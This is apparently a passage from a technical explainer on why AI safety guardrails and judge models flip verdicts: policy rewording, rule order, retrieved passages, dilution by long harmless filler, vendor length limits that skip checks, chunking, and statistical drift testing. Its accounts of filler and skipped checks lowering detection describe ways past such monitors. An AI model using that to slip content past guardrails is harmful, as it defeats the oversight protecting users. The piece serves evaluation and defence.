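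Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did study policies, and they separated rewording from noise. They tested language models used as judges of AI agents rather than guardrails, but the task has the same form. The judge reads a written policy and a record of what an agent did, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". One model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged 500 records, and the others judged 200 to 300, all at temperature zero. Another language model rewrote the policy, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept its meaning on six points, such as the exceptions and the burden of proof. Each judge also read the unchanged policy three times. The measure is the excess flip rate:

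$$
\Delta=P(\text{flip after a rewrite})-P(\text{flip on a plain rerun})
$$

The table gives this excess for three kinds of rewrite, alongside the noise. The last column gives the plain flip rate when the rule itself changed from strict to lenient, for example from "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

| Judge | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved to the front | Noise | Strict to lenient |
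|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% | 59.0% |

Replacing words in the policy with synonyms had little effect on verdicts, except with Gemini. Moving the exceptions had a larger effect on most of the small models. The paper gives 9.1% as the largest excess over the rerun rate, but its figure for Gemini is higher, at 10.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model, changed its verdict no more often after a rewrite than on a rerun with the same policy text.

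In the study by Weng and colleagues, changing the rule flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any rewrite did, and all but one of those flips went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that judges react to meaningless and meaningful edits "with comparable strength". A flip rate of around 50% may even have been about right, since the human labellers' own strict and lenient verdicts differed on half of the records in the main sample from that benchmark. The study does establish that rewrites that keep the rule's meaning make the smaller models less reliable, and an operator would choose one of these models for a fast guardrail.

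Rewording the policy also changes verdicts in clear-cut cases. On records where the human labels agreed, the excess was still 2.7% to 6.5% for the four smaller models. In one of the paper's examples, an agent refuses a plainly illegal request, and the judge labels this "unsafe" every time until the exceptions are moved to the front of the policy, then labels it "safe". This is a positive flip, so rewording can also correct a mistake by accident.

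A model that performs well under one policy may perform badly under another. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess of the four small models under the main policy, but the highest under a second policy with a different structure. The judges also changed their verdicts on mostly different records, so an operator can't rely on another team's list of messages prone to verdict changes.

Even text that isn't part of any rule can change verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers, audit dates and similar notes to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model, mostly towards "unsafe". The 10.5% was for GPT-5.4-mini, whose verdicts flip 6.8% of the time even without an edit, but noise alone wouldn't favour one direction so strongly. Operators who want to label policy versions should probably keep the labels in a separate record, out of the model's input.

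Rewording can have a much larger effect than these figures suggest. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge used each prompt to assess the same answers from six chat models to 400 harmful requests. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the prompt. Among prompts that differed only in their surface wording, the gap still reached 20.1 percentage points, which means that at least a fifth of the verdicts differed between two of those prompts. For GPT-4.1's answers, which the judge rarely called harmful, the gap across all 12 prompts was only 2.1 points.

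One set of wordings was consistently the strictest. When its prompts gave the judge a persona, they used a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the milder sets used a "senior AI safety evaluator". There is no obvious reason why the specialist should be stricter, and Zhang doesn't claim to know. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which wording gave better verdicts. It also has no reruns to measure noise, but only very large noise that pushed most answers in the same direction could produce such gaps.

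### Changing the format, order or length

A guardrail can be equally accurate with two versions of a policy and still give different verdicts on the same message. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Spotify by having GPT-4o-mini sort playlist requests into categories such as "Hate", "Self Harm" and "not violating". The model was right 78.90% of the time with a version of the policy that had altered punctuation and 78.97% with a more concise version. But its accuracy on individual categories differed between the two versions, and it classified some requests differently. Two sets of verdicts can differ only where at least one is wrong, so these could have differed on up to 42% of requests, the sum of the two error rates.

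Bullet points and sections gave the best accuracy in that experiment, and a wordy version gave the worst. But when Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy in stages, average accuracy rose, more in some categories than in others. The two results are compatible if extra words help only when they add information. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a newer guard performs well on both short and long policies, but it tests them on different messages, so the comparison can't show what happens when an operator lengthens a policy.

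*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) provides the best evidence on how rule order affects specialised guard models. It shuffled the rules given to four models without changing any rule. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply whatever rules an operator supplies, fell from 81.7% accuracy to an average of 74.2%. GuardReasoner-3B, which writes out its reasoning, rose from 60.7% to 67.1%. When Qwen3-4B, a general model, reasoned before answering, shuffling barely changed its accuracy, from 77.3% to 77.7%.

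| Model | Change in accuracy after shuffling | Messages with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | −7.4 points | 86.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | +6.4 points | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.8 points | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | +0.4 points | 89.1% |

The reasoning model's accuracy stayed stable, but its verdicts changed on about one message in nine. The large standard deviations of the consistency figures, which Li and colleagues take as a further sign of arbitrary flips, add no evidence, because any yes-or-no measure with the same averages would have them. The paper also doesn't report how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same, so some of these flips might have occurred without any shuffling.

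### When an edit should change the verdict but doesn't

Operators also edit policies to change verdicts, and guards can fail to apply the change. Li and colleagues took messages that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with reasoning, but DynaGuard did so in only 36%. If the shop's guardrail behaved like DynaGuard, the shop could drop its ban on discussing security tags and still have 64 of every 100 questions about them blocked.

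The likely reason is that a guard learns during training what harmful text usually looks like, and its verdicts depend partly on that instead of on the policy it is given. Such a guard may look stable when an operator only rewords the policy. Even a guard that ignored the policy altogether would pass every rewording test, so Weng and colleagues also tested changes to the rules.

Li and colleagues offer their own guard, also called LPG, as a remedy. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) ran the same kind of test on 182 cases that LPG had flagged. Deleting the violated rule changed the verdict to "safe" in 44.5% of cases, but replacing it with its permissive opposite, in the same place on the list, did so in only 7.1% (about 13 cases). LPG therefore seems to have the same fault it was meant to fix. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) likewise found, for images, that recognising unsafe content and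 following a changed policy are different abilities.

A small experiment with another guard shows that editing the rules can work only partly. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a classifier with two outputs, one for whether an action complies with the rules and one for whether it is safe. They edited rules on matters such as data storage, and tested 30 actions whose correct verdict changed and 30 whose correct verdict did not. The compliance output was right on 21 of the changed cases and all 30 unchanged ones. The safety output was right on all 30 changed cases but only 24 unchanged ones.

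One edit cut the time a company may keep data from 90 days to 30. The safety output marked all six actions that now broke the limit as unsafe, while the compliance output still marked them as compliant. But the safety output also marked keeping data for 14 days as unsafe, although this was legal before and after the edit. An operator who checked only the violations or only the legal cases would have missed one output's errors.

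The same guard sorted 23 of 24 actions correctly with the original list of categories, but only 18 with the list reversed. However, reversing the branches of the tree it uses to find the relevant policy changed none of 200 results.

### Contextual calibration

If an edit moves all scores in the same direction, an operator can try to measure the shift and remove it. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this with an empty message. An empty message contains no evidence of a violation, so its score shows how far the prompt itself makes the model lean towards "unsafe". The method divides the probability of each label by the probability that the same label gets for the empty message, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With two labels this amounts to dividing odds:

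$$
\frac{s_{\text{corrected}}}{1-s_{\text{corrected}}}=\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}\bigg/\frac{s(\varnothing)}{1-s(\varnothing)}
$$

where $s(\varnothing)$ is the score of the empty message. Suppose that a message scores 0.70 under the old prompt and 0.90 under the new one, and that the empty message scores 0.30 and 0.60.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the message | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Odds of the message | 2.33 | 9.00 |
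| Score of the empty message | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Odds of the empty message | 0.43 | 1.50 |
| Message's odds divided by empty message's odds | 5.44 | 6.00 |
| Corrected score | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The gap of 0.20 shrinks to about 0.01. The operator also has to correct the threshold. A threshold of 0.75 under the old prompt has odds of 3. Dividing those odds by 0.43 gives about 7, so the corrected threshold is 0.875. The message now passes under both prompts, whereas it would have failed under the new one without the correction.

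Dividing odds subtracts the same amount from every message's log-odds, so the method can undo a uniform shift but not a reordering.

Liu and colleagues tried contextual calibration on guard models in the study of overconfidence described earlier. They kept each guard's prompt fixed and measured whether the method brought scores closer to observed frequencies, so they did not test how well it undoes the effect of an edit. Their results show that the empty message is a risky reference point. On users' prompts, expected calibration error fell slightly for all three versions of Llama Guard (from 16.1% to 15.4% for version 3, for example) but rose from 14.4% to 24.1% for WildGuard. On responses, it rose from 11.4% to 33.3% for MD-Judge.

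The damage came from treating WildGuard's correct score for a blank message as a bias. WildGuard gave a message consisting of a single space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so its odds of being unsafe were about 0.005. Dividing by 0.005 multiplies every message's odds of being unsafe by about 200. A message that WildGuard scored at 0.01 would end up at 0.67 and be blocked at a threshold of 0.5.

The opposite mistake is possible with other policies. One of Databricks' sample prompts flags every message that isn't about the customer's product. An empty message isn't about the product, so it might score high simply because of that rule.

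The correction also fails when an edit affects only one category. Imagine that a rewording raises the score of every question about theft and leaves the rest alone. The empty message keeps its old score, so the method finds nothing to correct, and the questions about theft stay too high. If the empty message happened to move along with them, the method would lower the scores of questions about gift cards as well, for no reason. Zhang's results suggest that uneven effects of this kind are common. Across the 12 prompts, the share of answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 points for requests about copyright, 5.4 for misinformation and nothing at all for harassment. (Copyright was also the topic on which Larsen's chat models were most erratic.)

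An operator can get a better estimate by running a few hundred stored messages under both prompts and comparing the scores in each category. Liu and colleagues tested a related method, batch calibration, which uses the average score over a batch of unlabelled messages as its reference point. On users' prompts, it did worse than the empty-message method for most guards, probably because the average also depends on how many violations the batch contains. This should mostly stop being a problem when both prompts are run on the same messages, since the number of violations doesn't change. All of these corrections need scores from the model's logits, so they can't be used with guardrails that return only a word.

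### The price of a quick correction

Editable policy text is popular because it can be changed quickly. If a video about removing security tags with a magnet spreads on a Friday morning, the shop can add a sentence to its policy and have the new rule in force by lunchtime. With a classifier trained on labelled examples, someone would have to collect and label questions about magnets, then retrain and test the model. That delay could do the shop more harm than a few wrong verdicts.

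Each edit changes the classifier for every message, even if the edit is only a comma. Palla and colleagues note that documenting every small edit is tedious, but leaving some out makes it hard to explain later why enforcement changed. They suggest keeping a "prompt genealogy", a history of each change and the reason for it, like the history programmers keep for code. Since punctuation can change verdicts, the history should include the exact text of each version, which software can save automatically.

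Operators can also limit how far an edit reaches. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a moderation system that compares new content with stored precedents, so operators can change the policy by relabelling precedents without changing the models. A relabelled precedent should mainly affect similar content. Databricks recommends a simpler approach, which is to use a separate guardrail for each concern, so that rewording the prompt about theft can't change the verdict of the guardrail that checks for personal data. But a message then has to pass every guardrail, and five guardrails that each wrongly block 0.5% of acceptable messages could together block up to 2.5%.

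## Why does the same message get a different verdict in a different context?

A customer asks the shop's assistant, "How do I get it off without damaging it?" The guardrail should allow the question if the customer's previous message was "I paid for this coat and the tag is still on", but block it if the previous message was "I've hidden a coat under my jacket and the tag is still on". It should allow "Do you sell gift cards?" after either message.

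A verdict that changes with the context isn't necessarily a fault. A guardrail goes wrong if it reacts to irrelevant text, for example by blocking the question about gift cards because of the hidden coat, or if it ignores text that determines the right verdict. The Databricks guardrail receives only the last user message, so it gives "How do I get it off without damaging it?" the same verdict in both conversations, and one of those verdicts must be wrong.

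Earlier turns, retrieved documents and account history can all change a guardrail's verdict even when its instructions stay the same, including any system prompt that the application passes on.

### Harmless documents inside the query

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The shop's assistant might fetch its returns policy and put it before the customer's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guardrail's verdict.

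The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. For each query, a keyword search picked five passages from English Wikipedia, each at least 1,000 characters long. Five guardrails judged every query with and without its passages at temperature zero: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and the general models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which were given a Llama Guard prompt. To test the same models as output guardrails, the researchers collected 54,179 answers to the queries from eight language models. Each guardrail judged each answer twice, once after the plain query and once after the query with passages. The researchers also tested the guardrails on 1,569 safe queries of a kind that guardrails tend to block by mistake.

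| What the guardrail judged | Verdicts that flipped, on average | Share of flips for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 10.9% | 72% |
| Answers to harmful queries | 8.4% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |
| Safe queries | About 14% | 33% |

The averages combine guardrails with very different flip rates. On harmful queries, the rate ranged from 3% for gpt-oss-120b to 24% for Llama Guard 4. On answers, it ranged from 5% to 15%, and the guardrails ranked differently. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable on queries but the least stable on answers, so an operator can't infer a guardrail's stability on one from its stability on the other.

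The 72% figure probably understates the damage, because it weights the five guardrails equally even though some had more flips than others. Llama Guard 4 had by far the most, and about 90% of its flips were for the worse. The passages raised the guardrails' miss rate on harmful queries by 7.3%. If that means percentage points, about 9.1 of the 10.9 points of flips were for the worse and 1.8 for the better, so 83% of all flips were for the worse.

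One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. On answers, the flip rate for gpt-oss-20b was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other models' rates rose by at most 1.5 points. Extra passages had more effect on the direction of the flips. For Llama Guard 4 as an input guardrail, 55.1% of flips were for the worse with one passage and 94.7% with ten. With one passage, the new errors and the corrections almost offset each other, so the error rate barely changed. With ten, nearly every flip was a harmful query that the guardrail had caught without the passages and now missed.

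The choice of passages mattered less. Random passages flipped fewer verdicts than relevant ones for three of the five input guardrails, but more for Llama Guard 4. A different search method also reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them.

The results on harmful and safe queries both suggest that the passages push verdicts towards "safe". This shift causes errors on harmful queries but corrects the verdict on safe queries that the guardrail had wrongly blocked. She et al. suggest that guardrails may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content.

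Verdicts on answers don't show the same tendency. The researchers checked 200 flips on answers by hand, including 50 on answers to safe queries. Of the 200, 93 went from "safe" to "unsafe" and 107 went from "unsafe" to "safe". Since 127 flips were for the worse, at least 20 of those must have been new false alarms rather than missed violations.

Two attempted fixes helped little. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on answers. (The smaller model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases.) Rewriting the prompts to tell the guardrails to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips for three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails, but for four of the input guardrails, a larger share of the flips were then for the worse.

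The test's set-up affects how well these figures apply to a product. The test put the passages inside the user's turn, with an instruction to answer the question that followed. An input guardrail therefore assessed a turn that was mostly Wikipedia text, so the message had changed as well as its surroundings. The results on answers show the effect of context more clearly, because the assessed text stayed the same.

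The study also reports no reruns of unchanged queries, so some of the flips may be run-to-run noise. Noise could account for much of the 3% for gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, but it is unlikely to explain the 24% for Llama Guard 4, which writes its label immediately. It also can't easily explain the rise in missed queries, since noise should produce about as many flips in each direction.

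### Dilution

Harmless text can lower a score just by taking up most of the input. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 15 guardrail configurations, the share of harmful texts caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of safe texts that passed fell by only 1.3 points. The table shows the share of harmful texts that five of the configurations caught.

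| Guardrail | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

WildGuard's collapse has a second cause, the format of its outputs. At the greatest length, the software couldn't read about 40% of them, and the researchers counted those as errors.

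To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues also filled the space with copies of the harmful text instead of Wikipedia text. The detection rate fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with the copies, and from 76.0% to 25.1% with the harmless filler. Length alone lowers detection somewhat, but most of the loss comes from the harmful text making up less of the input.

The mechanism involves attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on filler leaves less for the harmful text. In six of the guardrails, the total weight on the harmful text at the point where the label is produced fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest inputs, and the log-odds fell with it. When the researchers restricted the guardrails to the harmful text, the share caught rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

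Differences in setup may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that extra passages cause few extra flips. Five Wikipedia passages may come to only about 1,000 words, and She and colleagues put the query at the end with the label "Question", while Chen and colleagues tried several positions, including the middle of the filler. The two studies also agree that Llama Guard 4 did badly and that models from the gpt-oss family held up comparatively well.

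Dilution is easiest to calculate for a simple probe, which averages a score over all tokens. Suppose that a harmful request has 50 tokens that each contribute 3 to the log-odds, and that every token of harmless filler contributes −1. With $n$ tokens of filler, the average is

$$
f=\frac{50\times 3-n}{50+n}
$$

Without filler the log-odds are 3 and the score is 0.95. With 150 tokens of filler the score is 0.50, and with 450 it is 0.35. At a threshold of 0.5, the last of these passes, although the request hasn't changed. (In practice, text placed before the request can also change the activations of the request's own tokens.)

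A probe can instead use the highest-scoring token. Filler then can't dilute the request, but a single stray token among 10,000 harmless ones can block a message. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts performed poorly on long ones, and that one common design, which weights tokens by attention, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Designs that take maximums worked better. One of them averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so no single token decides the verdict. They estimated that training on long texts would cost more than ten times as much for similar results. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) cites separate evidence that probes are sensitive to changes in text length.

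### Judges that keep their verdict

Relevant context can have too little effect on a verdict. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models to judge user requests with a short explanation of an unfamiliar term, with no explanation, and with an explanation that belonged to a different request. Three of the models were specialised guards, and the rest were general-purpose.

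The test used two sets of requests. NovelPrompts contains 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2024, around when many of the models' training data ended. MultilingualPrompts contains 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which require local knowledge. Human annotators labelled both sets. Each judge ran five times at temperature zero.

On NovelPrompts, the right explanation raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for a gpt-oss model, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On MultilingualPrompts, explanations did not consistently help, and judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of requests. Irrelevant explanations did little harm to average performance on either set.

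Alloula and colleagues attribute this to what the judges had already learned. Verdicts changed about twice as often on NovelPrompts as on MultilingualPrompts, and more often on requests with rare words. If a judge has never seen a slang term, it has little basis for favoring one reading, so an explanation can have a large effect on its verdict. The effect tends to be smaller when the judge already associates the words with something safe or unsafe.

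Experiments with the judges' policy support this explanation. When the researchers rewrote the policy so that over 15% of the correct labels on MultilingualPrompts changed, the judges changed only about 5% of their verdicts. The judges changed more than twice as many when the researchers avoided the word "safety" in the prompt and had them sort requests into categories 1 and 2 under the same rules.

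Still, keeping 70% of verdicts isn't a fault in itself. An explanation in this study supplies knowledge that a judge may lack but never changes the right label, so a judge that was already right should keep its verdict. Judges had a balanced accuracy of about 67% on MultilingualPrompts with the standard policy, so perfect use of the explanations would have changed at most around a third of their verdicts. The lack of a consistent gain is more worrying, because it suggests that changed verdicts became wrong about as often as they became right.

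The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Adding Wikipedia passages flipped 10.9% of the guardrails' verdicts, so most verdicts stayed the same in both studies. The finding that irrelevant text did little harm is based on average F1, which can stay the same while verdicts flip in both directions. That study also added less text, since an explanation of a slang term takes a few sentences and five Wikipedia passages take at least 5,000 characters.

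A single guardrail can also make both errors. Suppose the threshold is at log-odds of 0. A violation with log-odds of 0.3 passes if an irrelevant passage lowers them by 0.5. "How do I get it off without damaging it?" might have log-odds of −2 on its own. If the confession about the hidden coat raises them by only 1, the question still passes, although it should now be blocked. The irrelevant passage has a smaller effect than the confession, but it flips the verdict because the violation was already close to the threshold.

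Neither study tests messages whose correct verdict depends on the previous turn, like the question about the coat. Testing them would require pairs of conversations that end in the same message but have opposite labels. To do well, a guardrail would have to use the context to change its verdict within each pair.

### Text that exceeds the limit

A guardrail can miss context in a long conversation. Every language model has a maximum input length, and vendors often set a lower limit. When a conversation exceeds the limit that applies, software may cut the text, split it, or not check it at all.

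Cutting off the beginning of a long conversation keeps the newest message but loses the early turns. Suppose a customer starts by saying "I paid for this coat", then discusses sizes and delivery at length before asking how to remove the tag. The guardrail might allow the question while the opening remark still fits in its input, but block the same question one turn later, when the remark has been cut. Cutting off the end is worse for a chat assistant, because the guardrail loses the message it is supposed to judge.

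Google Cloud's documentation for Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and responses, lists limits on how much text each filter accepts. The limit is 65,536 tokens, or roughly 262,000 characters, for the filters that detect harmful content and prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. The filter for sensitive data accepts about 130,000 tokens of English. If a text is too long and the filter finds nothing, the service reports that it skipped the check, not that it found no match. An application that blocks only on a match would let that text through. Model Armor also scans only the first 256 web links in a text, so moving a link further down a long document can change the result.

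Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a much lower limit of 10,000 characters for text analysis and advises developers to split longer texts. The service's Prompt Shields feature, which detects attacks on language models, accepts a prompt of up to 10,000 characters and up to five documents totaling another 10,000. Microsoft's page seems to date from 2024, but TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield*, the manual for a gateway that can use the feature, also gives a limit of 10,000 characters per request. Longer prompts fail, it adds, unless the gateway splits them.

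Vendors can change these limits. Another version of Google Cloud's Model Armor documentation lists a 10,000-token limit for the filters that now accept 65,536 tokens, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists only 2,000 for prompt injection. Texts over the 2,000-token limit made detection less accurate without producing an error. If a vendor raises a limit, the guardrail checks parts of long documents that it used to skip, so some verdicts may change even though the model, threshold and documents are the same.

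### Checking a document in pieces

Splitting a document into pieces lets a guardrail with a low length limit process all of it. It also counteracts dilution, because a harmful sentence makes up a larger share of a short piece than of the whole document. In tests by Chen and colleagues on five benchmarks, splitting raised the average performance of six guardrails by 22% when the settings depended on the length of the text. A method that sharpened the guardrails' attention raised it by 13%.

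The drawback is that each piece gives the guardrail another chance to raise a false alarm. If each of $k$ pieces has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, independently of the others, and any alarm blocks the document, then

$$
P(\text{document blocked})=1-(1-p)^k
$$

With $p=1\%$ and 20 pieces, the guardrail blocks 18% of acceptable documents. To bring that down to 1%, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per piece. That requires a higher threshold, which lets more violations through.

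In real documents, the verdicts on different pieces aren't independent. If one page of a medical leaflet triggers a false alarm, the other pages probably will too, because they use similar words. False alarms are then concentrated in fewer documents, so the guardrail blocks fewer than 18% of all the documents. If all the pieces of a document always got the same verdict, the figure would be only 1%. An operator can find the real figure by running a sample of acceptable long documents through the whole process.

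Splitting can also separate a sentence from the words that explain it. "I paid for this coat" may end up in one piece and the question about the tag in the next. If the software cuts at fixed lengths, adding a sentence at the top of a document moves every later cut, so an unedited passage can get a different verdict. Overlapping the pieces helps but requires more checks.

A longer text can also be more likely to be blocked because of a technical failure. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that splits the whole text into pieces of up to 10,000 characters and checks them one after another, with no limit on the number of pieces. By default, it blocks the request if any check fails or times out. If one check in 1,000 failed, a text of 20 pieces would have about a 2% chance of being blocked for a reason unrelated to its content.

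### Conversation and account history

A guardrail that reads the whole conversation can recognise a request spread over several turns. It can also give a new message a higher score because of an earlier one. Suppose a customer jokes about shoplifting, the guardrail blocks the joke, and the software leaves it in the conversation. The question about security tags might then score 0.60 instead of 0.48. In a new chat, the question would score 0.48 again and pass.

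Guardrails that accept conversations of several turns don't all handle them equally well. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested two such guardrails on conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard had a ROC-AUC of 0.997, close to perfect, but the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695.

The context can also include an account's earlier requests. According to an OpenAI help page for GPT-5.6, the company runs additional automated checks on some requests involving cybersecurity or biology. The content of a request or response can trigger a check. If an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems classify as potentially risky, the checks may run on every request it sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject.

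Two people can therefore send the same request and get different treatment. OpenAI planned to apply account-level checks across Codex and ChatGPT, so work in one product could affect requests in the other. The checks are temporary, but their length depends on recent activity, and new risky activity can extend them.

If an answer passes the extra check, the user only notices a delay, but if it fails, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. OpenAI may also offer to retry the request with a smaller model that doesn't use these checks. It promises not to make that switch without telling the user, as happened in the rerouting that Codex users discovered in February.

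Account history is harder for an outside observer to examine than a conversation. A user can copy the conversation into a new chat, but can't see or reset the account's risk level.

### Judging the answer together with the question

Whether a reply is harmful can also depend on its context. "Between two and three in the afternoon" is a harmless reply to "When is the shop quietest?" but not to "When is nobody watching the door?" An output guardrail that reads only the reply has to give it the same verdict in both cases.

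In Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, one read the user's prompt and another read Claude's answer, but the second couldn't see the prompt. In January 2026 Anthropic described a replacement, an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer along with the conversation that led to it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it first assesses the prompt by itself, then reassesses the exchange at intervals while Claude writes. A prompt can therefore pass at first and lead to a block partway through the answer. If Claude words its answer differently the next time, the same prompt may get through.

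Anthropic compared the two systems by paying people to look for ways around them. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system (about 0.019 per 1,000) and 2 in 226,000 on the new one (about 0.009 per 1,000). The company set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, so the new one didn't gain its advantage by blocking more of those chats.

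Testers found too few weaknesses to establish how large the improvement is. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have revealed about four weaknesses, and testers would find two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference. Other evidence also suggests that the new system is better. Four of the weaknesses in the old system worked on all eight test questions and took testers an average of 27 hours to find. The new system had one such weakness, which took 100 hours to find.

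The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model had to read the answers. Anthropic then added a first classifier that needed less compute and passed only about a tenth of the traffic on to the exchange classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4, while the rate of serious weaknesses stayed about the same.

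Reading the exchange also means that a change in the user's prompt can flip the verdict on an identical answer. This is intended when the prompt changes what the answer means. But a long, irrelevant prompt might also flip the verdict, as the Wikipedia passages did for the output guardrails that She and colleagues tested. Anthropic's published figures cover attacks and refusals on ordinary traffic, but they don't include a test that keeps the answer fixed while changing harmless text around it.

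## How can drift be told from noise and traced to its cause?

Suppose the shop's guardrail allowed the question about security tags on Monday and blocked it on Thursday. On Tuesday the operator moved to a new version of the guardrail's model, and on Wednesday somebody reworded the policy. Either change could have caused the flip, but it could also have been chance, because a guardrail that samples its verdict often gives different verdicts on a message that scores 0.48.

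Telling these explanations apart takes more than one message. The operator needs a paired replay, which means running the same stored messages before and after a change and comparing the two verdicts on each one.

### Choosing the messages and measuring the noise

The stored set should contain many messages near the threshold, because those are the most likely to flip. In the earlier example, where an update added 0.4 to the log-odds, 0.3% of traffic scored close enough to flip. A random sample of 2,000 messages would contain only about six of these, which are easy to overlook. A set in which half the messages score between 0.3 and 0.7 would show the update's effect clearly. If the guardrail returns only a word and no score, the operator can run candidate messages several times and keep those whose verdicts vary, plus some clear cases to catch an update that breaks something badly.

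*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same thing for language model benchmarks. It shows that test items on which two models agree add to the work of testing but give no evidence about which model is worse. Dropping items that were unlikely to flip cut a large set of exam questions almost in half and kept most of the questions that did flip.

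The selection can create a false result, though. If the operator picks messages that the guardrail blocked in one run and uses that run as the baseline, the guardrail will have blocked some of them by chance and will allow them next time. All the flips then go from "block" to "allow", and the guardrail seems to have become more lenient. The operator can avoid this by rerunning the whole chosen set and using only the new run as the baseline.

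For each message, the operator stores the correct verdict as a label and the exact text the guardrail received, including earlier turns and retrieved documents. The labels have to stay fixed too. If a language model supplies them, replacing that model changes the results. For the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen measured flips on 32% of prompts with one judge and 27.3% with the other.

Next, the operator runs the set several times without changing anything. Five runs give ten pairs to compare, and the noise baseline is the average number of verdicts that differ between the two runs in a pair. These runs need the production temperature and, ideally, the same server load as the later ones, since other requests on a server affect numerical noise. If both versions of the guardrail are available, alternating between them keeps the load similar for both. Any cache that reuses verdicts for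 identical requests must be off, or the noise will appear to be zero.

Measuring noise normally takes at least two runs, but an operator who can read the token probabilities may be able to estimate it roughly from one. Fu and colleagues suggest this shortcut for numerical noise because, at a given token probability, the noise was similar in size in all the models they tested.

### Comparing verdicts message by message

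Suppose the operator replays 2,000 messages after the update and gets these verdicts:

| | New verdict: block | New verdict: allow |
|---|---|---|
| Old verdict: block | 382 | 18 |
| Old verdict: allow | 6 | 1,594 |

The guardrail used to block 400 of the 2,000 messages and now blocks 388 of the same messages, with 1,976 verdicts unchanged. If the two totals had come from separate samples of 2,000 messages, chance alone would produce a difference of 12 or more about 63% of the time.

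McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the messages whose verdicts changed. If the update made the guardrail neither stricter nor more lenient, each flip was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips from "block" to "allow" and $c$ flips the other way, the test statistic is

$$
\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(18-6)^2}{18+6}=6.0
$$

A value of 6.0 or more would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time ($p\approx0.014$), but this figure relies on an approximation that is poor for small counts. An exact calculation gives $p\approx0.023$, the probability that 24 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6. Either way, the guardrail has probably become more lenient on messages like these.

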